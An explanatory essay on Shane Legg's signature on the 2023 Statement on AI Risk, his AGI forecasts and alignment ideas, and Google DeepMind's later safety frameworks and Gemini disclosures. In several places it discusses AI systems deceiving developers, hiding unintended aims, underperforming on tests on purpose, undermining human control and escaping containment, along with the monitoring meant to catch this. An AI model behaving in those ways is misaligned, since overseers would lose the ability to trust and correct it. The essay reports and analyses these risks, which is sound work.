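# Shane Legg's signature on the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

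## What did Shane Legg sign in May 2023?

The Statement on AI Risk is a 22-word sentence about the possibility that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. Shane Legg, who signed it, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Legg has spent much of his career trying to build one, so his signature, unlike a climate scientist's, raises the question of what he committed himself to and whether his company has acted accordingly.

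### The sentence and its purpose

The main clause of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks". The same sentence now appears in a newer copy of the page, titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

Extinction risk means the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The sentence Legg signed does not explain how that might happen. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), by the German broadcaster DW, drew an explanation from the center's newsletter, which had just set out the views of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a signatory. Bengio described four routes, none of which people had to accept in order to sign. A malicious person could instruct an AI to do harm. People could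 specify a goal badly, and the AI could draw the wrong conclusion from it. An AI could adopt subgoals that help with its task but do too much harm. And AIs could come under something like evolutionary pressure to behave selfishly, as animals do. The second and third routes are problems of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers intend.

In a short preamble, the center said that people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the worst risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet because colleagues seem unworried, and those colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names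 can end that silence even if it contains no new information about AI.

In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their concerns only in private. He said it was short because it had to suit experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and the remedies, and because a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message".

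### Who signed

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, by Roose's count. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, head the list, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

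Several of Legg's colleagues at Google DeepMind also signed, including then chief executive Demis Hassabis, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and the researchers David Silver and Ian Goodfellow. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, signed as well. Mustafa Suleyman, who had by then left to run Inflection AI, also signed, so all three founders of DeepMind are on the list. The center printed an employer beside each name, but they signed as individuals, and neither Google nor Google DeepMind is a signatory.

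Legg was an early signatory of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Someone forwarded a copy to Link, an Australian mailing list, when the statement had fewer signatories, and Legg is ninth in that copy, directly after Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. On the later list, three more people precede him: the congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The center evidently did not list people in the order they signed, so Legg's ninth place is weak evidence that he signed early. His presence on the list before those three were added is better evidence. The copy does not show whether he signed before 30 May or in the days after.

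### Legg's career and what he controls

Legg, a New Zealander, earned his doctorate in Switzerland under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence" (2008), grew out of work on theoretical models of extremely intelligent machines. Earlier that decade, he and the researcher Ben Goertzel had brought the term AGI into use, when most AI researchers thought the subject close to lunacy. He met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where he was a postdoctoral researcher, and they founded DeepMind with Suleyman the following year. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023, a few weeks before the statement appeared. Legg had talked publicly about the danger since 2011.

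By 2017 Legg was leading DeepMind's safety work, supervising recruitment and deciding where the company should focus its efforts. At Google DeepMind he has led the technical AGI safety team. In September 2026 he also became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI and its effects on society. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, named the institute's directors as Legg, Hassabis and Manyika, all of whom signed the statement in 2023. In their launch essay, they require AGI to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

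The DeepMind Institute gives Legg a public voice but no authority over products. Curi (2026) described the institute's aims in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* as making academic research accessible to the public and showing a diversity of views. The institute warns on its site that its pieces "should not be read as Google's official view".

Other people run the models. On 5 August 2026 Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contained messages to staff from Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis gave up his operational duties to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, became senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind. He oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini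 app, and reports to Pichai. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. The change may have been smaller than it looked, since Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Legg in these messages or said who gives final approval for a release. The reporting line suggests that Kavukcuoglu does and, above him, Pichai. Legg can direct safety research and argue for caution from a senior position, but his known roles do not include the power to stop a launch. Google's decisions are therefore not necessarily his.

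### A belief, an appeal or a promise?

Signing this sentence could mean stating a belief about the danger, appealing to governments, or making a promise about one's own conduct. People who accuse a signatory of hypocrisy often read the signature as a promise, which is the reading with the least support in the text.

Signing the statement implies only a minimal belief, that the risk of extinction from AI is not negligible, since nobody could sensibly rank it with nuclear war otherwise. The statement gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two can both sign it in good faith. Even the lower figure means 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, more than enough to justify ranking the risk with pandemics. The statement Legg signed therefore doesn't include his own estimates.

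The sentence is also an appeal, since it is about what "should be" a priority, but as DW observed, it does not specify who should be responsible for reducing the risk. Governments are the obvious candidates, because states have to cooperate on pandemics and nuclear war. In the press release, Hendrycks said that the task would "require global action" and called on both governments and the AI industry to confront it. That was the organiser's interpretation, which the signatories did not sign, but it fits the word "global" better than an appeal to governments alone would.

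The statement contains no promise and sets no deadline, so a signatory could go back to training a larger model the next morning without breaking his word. But someone who thinks the whole world should treat a danger as a priority presumably thinks AI companies should too, and may fairly be asked whether he does so where he has influence. If he does not, he is being inconsistent, which is less serious than breaking a promise and harder to prove, because the statement does not specify how much effort would be enough. Its only benchmark is a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and people disagree about how well the world handles those.

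The statement that Legg signed was less demanding than an open letter from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, organised that letter, and more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it. They warned of an "out-of-control race" and asked for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models, so a reader could check in September whether the laboratories had complied. Legg's statement includes no call for a pause or a law, and no later event could show that anyone had violated it. The difference is reflected in who signed. Bengio signed both texts, but Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that executives of the major AI companies had stayed away from the March letter.

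### The objections of 2023

Some critics saw the statement as advertising. The Los Angeles Times cited its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doomsaying about the power of AI "serves your marketing strategy". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the center's funding opaque, and the center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funders. Kantrowitz also wondered whether the campaign was connected with the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say in how legislators wrote them. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the journalist Natasha Lomas complained that the statement lobbied policymakers to work on risk instead of calling for a pause, which would have threatened OpenAI's lead.

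It is reasonable to suspect that the executives who signed had a commercial motive. Hendrycks remarked that many people in the industry had long been worried in private, but outsiders cannot check private worries. A commercial motive explains much less about the other signatories, such as Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor at Stanford who helped to invent modern cryptography and was not selling a chatbot. It also fits Legg rather poorly. He was voicing the same worry in 2011, when DeepMind was a year-old start-up and a reputation for fearing AI was more likely to damage a researcher's standing than to win customers. Google may still have benefited commercially in 2023, but commerce is an unlikely origin for Legg's belief.

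Other critics thought talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed some of their examples: algorithms that amplify harm, exploited labour, stolen data, and the resources that AI consumes as the climate worsens. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted in Salon, dismissed the extinction claim and named global warming and nuclear weapons as the "real, existing risks".

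The organisers had a fuller reply to the charge that the statement distracted from present harms. Hendrycks had said on the day of publication that the industry and governments were grappling with misinformation and malicious use and needed "to also" face the larger danger. A week later the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* argued that the two sets of problems share remedies. Making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause would cover copyright infringement and also help with chemical weapons. Requiring that humans be able to override an AI's decisions would guard against both bias and systems with misaligned goals. Both proposals came from the AI Now Institute, a group better known for its work on present harms, and the center endorsed them. This answers the claim that the two causes must conflict, but it does not show that newspapers and ministers kept giving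 present harms enough of their limited attention.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and said that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. A week before the statement, the White House had published a research plan that called for work on existential risk from AGI, months after its press secretary had laughed at the idea. The Center for AI Safety also pointed to this plan, but the statement cannot have caused it.

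### What the signatories have said since

Lila Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, talked about her own signature in August 2026. In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out humanity are above zero*, Royle (2026) reported that she said of the likelihood of extinction, "It's not zero", and that anything beyond that would be guessing. She added that it would be irresponsible of the company not to talk about existential risk. She said two questions keep her up at night, whether "we" are doing everything possible to reduce the risks and whether they are doing everything possible to maximise the opportunity.

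Her first answer expresses about as much belief as the sentence requires. Her worry at night goes further, because it applies a priority for the world to her own company and holds the company to doing "everything we can," which is more than the statement requires of anyone. But Ibrahim was speaking for herself, three years later, so her account can't substitute for Legg's. He appears never to have explained in public why he signed, so any account of his reasons has to rely on what he has said about the danger on other occasions, beginning twelve years before the statement.

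## Why does Legg think AGI is dangerous, and why does he build it?

### The 2011 interview

In 2011 an interviewer emailed AI experts questions about the dangers of their field. Legg replied that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

An interviewer also asked Legg how probable human extinction was as a result of AI, on the condition that the AI was "badly done". He thought extinction would probably happen at some point, perhaps within a million years, with technology playing a part. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate.

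That range applies only if someone has already built AI badly, and Legg did not say how likely that was, so it is not his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. If the chance of AI being built badly were one in five, the overall risk would be 1% to 10%. A tenfold range is also close to a refusal to answer. Still, even a 1% risk is enough to support the 2023 statement, so Legg did not need to change his mind to sign it.

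Legg thought that the people who understood a human-level system would probably scale it up to something well beyond human ability, and that it would then be likely to improve itself. He would not guess how fast. Self-improvement could be very quick or it could be impossible, since even ideal algorithms might gain little intelligence from extra computing power. If a superintelligent machine did decide to get rid of people, he expected it to do so "pretty efficiently", so he thought prolonged human suffering unlikely.

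Legg thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he was wary of raising the alarm. He said that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might panic in secret and begin an arms race. He thought more money for safety would have a limited effect because the main obstacle was cultural. The subject would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI within their own lifetimes. The 2023 statement was an attempt to remove that obstacle. By then several companies were openly competing to build the most capable models, so the arms race he had warned of was also beginning.

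### How he describes the danger now

Legg has since become surer that machines will far exceed human intelligence. He made the case to the mathematician Hannah Fry in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw 200 megawatts. Signals in the cortex have a frequency of 100 or 200 hertz and travel at about 30 metres per second, while those in a computer run at ten billion hertz and travel at the speed of light. Including size, he counted advantages for machines of six to eight orders of magnitude on four dimensions, and concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit.

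The comparison makes it hard to believe that the brain is the best thinking device physics allows. It does not show how much more intelligence the extra watts would produce, an uncertainty Legg himself raised in 2011. He acknowledged on the podcast that computational complexity might keep a superintelligence from being much better than people at some things.

The unevenness of AI's abilities is itself a danger. A system can be superhuman at one task and fragile at another. Fry's example was an AI that became good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethics. Legg agreed that people who do not know a system's strengths and weaknesses cannot see how someone might misuse it.

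In April 2025 Legg and about 30 colleagues at Google DeepMind, with the safety researcher Rohin Shah as first author, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper sorts severe harms into four kinds. In misuse, a person directs the AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI does something harmful that it knows its developers did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper is mostly about misuse and misalignment, the two kinds that engineers can do most to address. An arms race of the sort Legg feared in 2011 is a structural risk, so the paper largely does not cover its remedies.

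The launch essay that Legg co-wrote for the DeepMind Institute lists fewer risks. Constantin reported that it names cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns, and then "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". The last refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. Legg had speculated about the same sequence in 2011, when nobody knew how to build such machines.

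### A forecast that has stayed at 50%

Legg formed his forecast around 2001, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for at least a few decades. That growth would make algorithms that improve with more computing power and data increasingly valuable. Researchers would therefore have a strong incentive to look for such algorithms, and he thought they would probably find them. Each success would make computers and data more valuable, which would attract more investment.

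Legg calculated from trends in computing that it should become possible during the 2020s to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected this to be the first step toward unlocking AGI, and by 2023 he thought the field had reached it.

The early steps of the 2001 argument have held up very well. The last step is weaker because it doesn't show that a lifetime's worth of data is the relevant threshold. Legg did not think more data would be enough. He told Patel that language models lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it, and that the fix would probably be a change of architecture. Two years later he still listed continual learning among their weaknesses, along with visual reasoning.

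In 2011 Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. TIME reported in 2023 that he still held to the 2028 estimate. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought him "pretty crazy" for it until that spring, when they changed their own estimates to between five and 20 years. In December 2025 he guessed that minimal AGI, his term for an AI that can do the cognitive things a typical person can do, was about two years away, with a range of one to five. In September 2026 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, according to *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*, an account of his Financial Times interview by the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. He rejected claims from OpenAI and Nvidia that AGI had already arrived, and doubted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires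 a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and 15 years later he still did. He must have taken the progress of those years as strong evidence that AGI was close, enough to offset its failure to appear so far. A straight line between his 2011 figures for 2018 and 2028 puts the chance of AGI by September 2026 at between 41% and 45%. In his view it had not come by then, so anyone who kept to the 2011 curve would have had to lower the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to between 9% and 15%, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year.

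The AGI he expects by 2028 is also less capable than what many people mean by the term. To pass his test, an AI must first match typical human performance on a large set of cognitive tasks. A team with full access to the system then gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. If the team finds none, he would call the system minimal AGI. The DeepMind Institute's stricter definition is closer to what he calls full AGI, a machine that can also match the exceptional physicist or composer. He has told the heads of British universities to expect AGI within ten years. The worst dangers he describes come from systems beyond either level, so his 2028 forecast is not a prediction of catastrophe.

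### His remedy: an AI that reasons about ethics

Legg told Patel that trying to contain or limit a truly powerful system is "probably not a winning strategy". Developers would have to make it ethical from the start, and his model for this was a person facing a hard moral decision. Such a person calms down instead of acting on the first impulse, lists the options, works out the consequences of each, weighs them against their values, and then chooses.

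To do the same, an AI would need a model of the world good enough to predict the results of its actions, an understanding of ethics at least as good as a very good ethicist's, and reliable reasoning to connect the two. Developers would set it up to analyse every decision this way, and people would check its reasoning. Society, not engineers, would have to decide which ethical principles it should apply. Legg doubted that an optimal ethics exists but was fairly sure people could agree on one that would lead to much better behaviour than pessimists fear.

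Legg borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. A language model that answers straight away is using something like System 1. The usual training methods reward the answers people prefer, which adjusts those first responses. He compared this to training yourself out of a bad habit, which can work, but there are far too many possible situations to correct the response to each one.

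Patel objected that people who worry about misaligned AI mainly fear that it will care about the wrong effects of its actions, even if it can predict them. He asked what would make a model follow the ethics its developers chose, since a model that has read everything will understand Maoist ethics as well as any other kind. Legg answered that developers should specify the principles and then check that the system follows them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. Patel replied that rewarding a model whenever it seems to follow the principles may teach it to deceive its developers. Legg agreed that reinforcement has "some dangerous aspects" and said that inspecting the model's reasoning was more robust.

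Patel had the stronger argument on this point. Legg also said that a system which consistently acts on good values would not undermine them, since that would be inconsistent. That may be true, but it assumes the system already has good values. When Patel asked how it would acquire them, Legg replied, "Yeah, that's the challenge." He mainly offered a way to detect failure, which would be valuable only if people can follow the system's reasoning and that reasoning is honest.

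Both conditions get harder to meet as systems improve. For the first, Legg put some hope in methods in which AI systems debate a question and people judge the debate with AI help. He mentioned Deliberative Dialogue, a project of this kind that Geoffrey Irving was leading at the company. For the second, he acknowledged on the Google DeepMind podcast in 2025 that someone has to check whether a model's stated reasoning is "an accurate reflection of what it's really trying to do". By then, models that wrote out their reasoning were widely used, and he called his proposal "system two safety". In one of the DeepMind Institute's first essays, two colleagues argued for keeping such reasoning readable.

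In the podcast, Legg also explains why he likes the idea. A simple rule such as "do not lie" fails when a lie would save someone from a killer, but a system that reasons can recognise the exception. It might also apply its principles more consistently than people do, and become more ethical as it became more intelligent. He didn't claim that the problem was solved or that any test could make a system completely safe. Developers would have to test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and withdraw it if it failed too often. However, the same reasoning ability could also let a system invent exceptions that aren't justified.

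The April 2025 paper relies less on the AI's good character. Against misuse, Legg and colleagues proposed finding out which dangerous capabilities a model has, then securing it against theft, restricting who can use those capabilities and monitoring how people use them. Against misalignment, they proposed training an aligned model, with AI assistance for the people who supervise it, and adding monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training fails. This second defence is a form of containment, which Legg thought in 2023 was unlikely to succeed. It makes sense as a backup because it can at least catch the failures of a system that is not yet far more capable than its overseers.

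### Will the solution come in time?

In the TIME profile, Legg gave a 70% chance that he and others would have solved alignment by 2028. "I have a feeling this is doable", he said. He complained that many pessimists had not updated their views as researchers overcame some early difficulties, such as getting machines to understand human values.

He did not combine this figure with his forecast for AGI, so the following calculation is not his. A 70% chance of a solution by 2028 leaves a 30% chance of none, and he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If the two events are independent, the chance of AGI without a solution by 2028 is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%.

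The arrival of AGI and a solution to alignment are probably not independent, so the two figures give only a range, from zero to 30%, for the chance of AGI arriving without a solution. The chance is zero if AGI arrives only in futures where someone has solved alignment, and 30% if it arrives in every future where no one has. Legg's views suggest a chance nearer the lower end, because he thinks that good ethical judgement depends on capability, so the progress that brings AGI should help with alignment too. An early breakthrough in capabilities would raise the chance by leaving researchers less time to solve alignment.

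None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of extinction. An unaligned minimal AGI might do limited harm, or its developers might notice the problem and keep it switched off. And even if alignment were solved, people could still misuse an AI that did exactly what they asked. Multiplying the 15% by the 5% to 50% from 2011 would not give the chance of extinction either, because Legg gave the figures 12 years apart and nobody ever defined "badly done". But the 15%, which comes from an optimist's figures, is still a large chance of a situation that Legg considers dangerous.

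### Why build something you fear?

Legg builds AGI partly because he thinks it could do enormous good. He told TIME that an extremely capable and ethical system could help with many of the world's problems. Other people share that hope without trying to build AGI, so it does not fully explain his career.

He gave a better reason in 2011, when the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and he did not see how to make something safe without understanding what it was. He thought some theory would be useful, but that abstract analysis would remain "very shaky" without a concrete grasp of AGI. He was partly right, since his own proposal depends on reading the written reasoning of language models, which nobody could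 have studied in 2011. But understanding a machine is different from racing to build the most powerful version of it. Researchers can learn much from models a step behind the most capable ones, and his argument does not show how much they need the newest model to learn the rest.

A company that was building AGI could also make the dangers of AGI a respectable subject. DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired around 2013, had already published on AGI safety, but he would agree to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities research would hurt his career. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group and that the group's papers had lent the field some credibility. He also raised the subject with job applicants, many of whom found it "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim told TIME that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's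 future.

Patel suggested to Legg that companies founded to make AI safer may have done more to speed up its capabilities. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg replied, citing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he said had changed people's minds. But he thought much of the progress would have happened "before too long anyway". ImageNet, the image collection that drew so much investment into the field, was not DeepMind's work. He said that researchers about to publish a good idea often find that somebody else has it too. He couldn't say whether DeepMind had on balance done more for safety or for capabilities.

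Legg was candid in leaving that open, but the words "before too long" are a weak spot in the defence. Solving alignment takes time, and his own 70% had a deadline attached. If DeepMind brought AGI forward by even two years, safety researchers may have needed that time. Every company in the field can also say that the others would have gone ahead, and when all of them act on that argument, they produce the arms race Legg warned about in 2011. And if rivals would have made the same discoveries without DeepMind, somebody else might also have made AGI safety respectable without it.

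Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, agrees with Legg that the risks are enormous, but he told TIME that they justify halting the development of ever more powerful systems. In a July 2023 poll by his institute, 62% of Americans said they were concerned about AI and 21% said they were excited. The poll can't settle whether a halt would make people safer, but it is relevant to who should decide, because a few companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else.

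If DeepMind alone had stopped, others would probably have carried on, perhaps with less interest in safety. Legg's reply to Colson is therefore much stronger against stopping alone than against a halt that all the leading developers observe. The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) reported that a former research engineer at the company had called for a coordinated global slowdown before AGI outpaces human control. On the podcast, Legg said that global competition may make superintelligence impossible to stop, and took this as a reason to work out how to make it ethical. But competition depends on what companies and governments choose to do, and someone who fears an arms race has good reason to want them to agree on a slower pace. In September 2026 he called one proposal to slow the release of new models "worth considering".

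## Has Google DeepMind kept the safety promises it has made since?

The statement Legg signed contained no promises, but his company, Google DeepMind, has made several since. In May 2024 it published its own rules for dangerous models, and four days later Google joined other companies in a set of international commitments. Both are voluntary but specific enough for outsiders to compare with the company's later actions.

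### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable that exist. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the current version, 3.1. The framework relies mainly on critical capability levels, the levels of an ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. To define a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable routes to a severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them.

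Three of the levels concern misuse. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The second applies a similar test to cyber attacks. The third, which Google calls exploratory, covers the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two more levels concern recursive self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can fully replace any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

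Google tests a new frontier model for these abilities before its first external release. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level between tests. Google gives a later version of the model the full assessment only if the version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A footnote allows Google to skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

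When a model reaches a critical level, Google must protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. It must also build and test safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on users' identity. Finally, it writes a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

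Google does not identify that function. The framework's governance section has a single paragraph on legal, compliance and safety reviews. Version 2.0 had listed the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council among the bodies that could approve the response to an alert. Legg was leading that council in April 2025. That role is the closest he is known to have come to formal authority under the framework, and it is unclear from version 3.1 whether he still has any.

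Under the framework, acceptable risk also depends partly on what competitors do. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. That is a fair way to estimate the added harm of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google itself writes that its recommended security levels will be of limited use unless the whole field applies them.

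### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer with such a framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides aims that its developers did not intend. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, widened the oversight of models that Google uses internally, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Internal oversight matters because a model that automates research could do damage before its release.

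Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. Google raised the security it recommends for the misuse levels, to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

The same revision removed misalignment as a separate domain and made its threshold a tracked level. A model reaches this level when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its own situation, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then assess the remaining risk periodically, but it does not have to write a safety case and recommends no particular security level. This lighter treatment is odd because loss of control is the danger closest to the one in the statement. But the threshold is meant as an early warning, with the stricter levels for AI research above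 it, and Google had previously called its whole approach to misalignment exploratory. On balance, version 3.1 is the strictest so far. The outside review reached a similar view, though it criticised the governance section as thin and the framework for still depending on Google's internal judgement.

### The Seoul commitments

Google was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep a risk below its threshold.

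The law firm Freshfields noted that the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google met that deadline, publishing version 2.0 six days before the Paris summit opened.

The framework covers deployment much better than development. For the misuse levels, Google requires adequate safeguards before an external release, but not before internal use or further development. For the AI research levels, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Only the security condition applies to development, and Google can satisfy it by matching the security of comparable models. In the framework, Google never names a point at which it would stop training a model.

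Google could reply that an unreleased model can't help a terrorist, and that nobody can test safeguards on a model that doesn't exist. This is a good answer for misuse, but a poor one for a model that might evade its overseers or automate AI research, because those dangers begin inside the company. Nothing suggests that Google has yet had a model whose risks it could not reduce, so it has not broken the duty. But if it did have such a model, its own rules would not clearly require it to keep the duty.

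### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The first serious accusation was about openness. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on significant new models.

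TIME reported that Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model's release, with only a brief section on safety. A longer version followed on 28 April, with results from tests for dangerous capabilities. The model showed significant progress in areas such as hacking, but did not reach a dangerous level. In the 9 May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google put off its detailed technical report until the 2.5 models became "generally available". Google had labelled the March release experimental, so by its own account the full report was not yet due. But Google chooses those labels, and members of the public were already using the model.

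On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis from British parliamentarians. Press reports counted 60 signatories, but PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card had no real detail on external evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part. They asked for a fixed timetable for future safety reports.

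Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This was true but omitted that UK AISI had been given access only after the release on 25 March, as Google told TIME. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

The signatories had a weaker case on testing than on disclosure. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before they deploy a model. Google said it had done so, and nobody has shown otherwise. The commitments do not oblige a company to give a government access before release. But they do require it to be open with the public about how it carries them out, and to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risk, if they do. Google breached the duty to explain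 when it did not directly answer the question about the institute for about five months. The late card is a closer call, because the commitments set no deadline. Still, people need a safety report when they are deciding whether to use or regulate a model, so a report published three weeks after launch fails at much of its purpose.

### What changed with Gemini 4

Google's reporting has improved a great deal since then. It published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, the same month it released the model. It went further with Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026.

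On 30 September Google announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for now, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The first users were vetted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described their version as free of the usual guardrails. This gives defenders a head start in finding and repairing weaknesses, but it also gives some people outside Google an unrestricted model. Google released Argon generally on 13 October. Two hours after announcing the release, it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), by Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa.

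The full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is also dated October and runs to more than 90 pages. Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, and independent outsiders tested it for all three. In the weapons tests, Google also considered whether Argon might have noticed that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose, which would make a reassuring score unreliable. Google then tested how well its safeguards against cyber attacks and against chemical and biological harm resisted attempts to get around them.

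Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. This implies that Argon had not reached even the lower of the two levels for AI research. Google is well placed to measure this because it can observe its own laboratory, but it also has an interest in the answer, since reaching the level would bring stricter security and a safety case.

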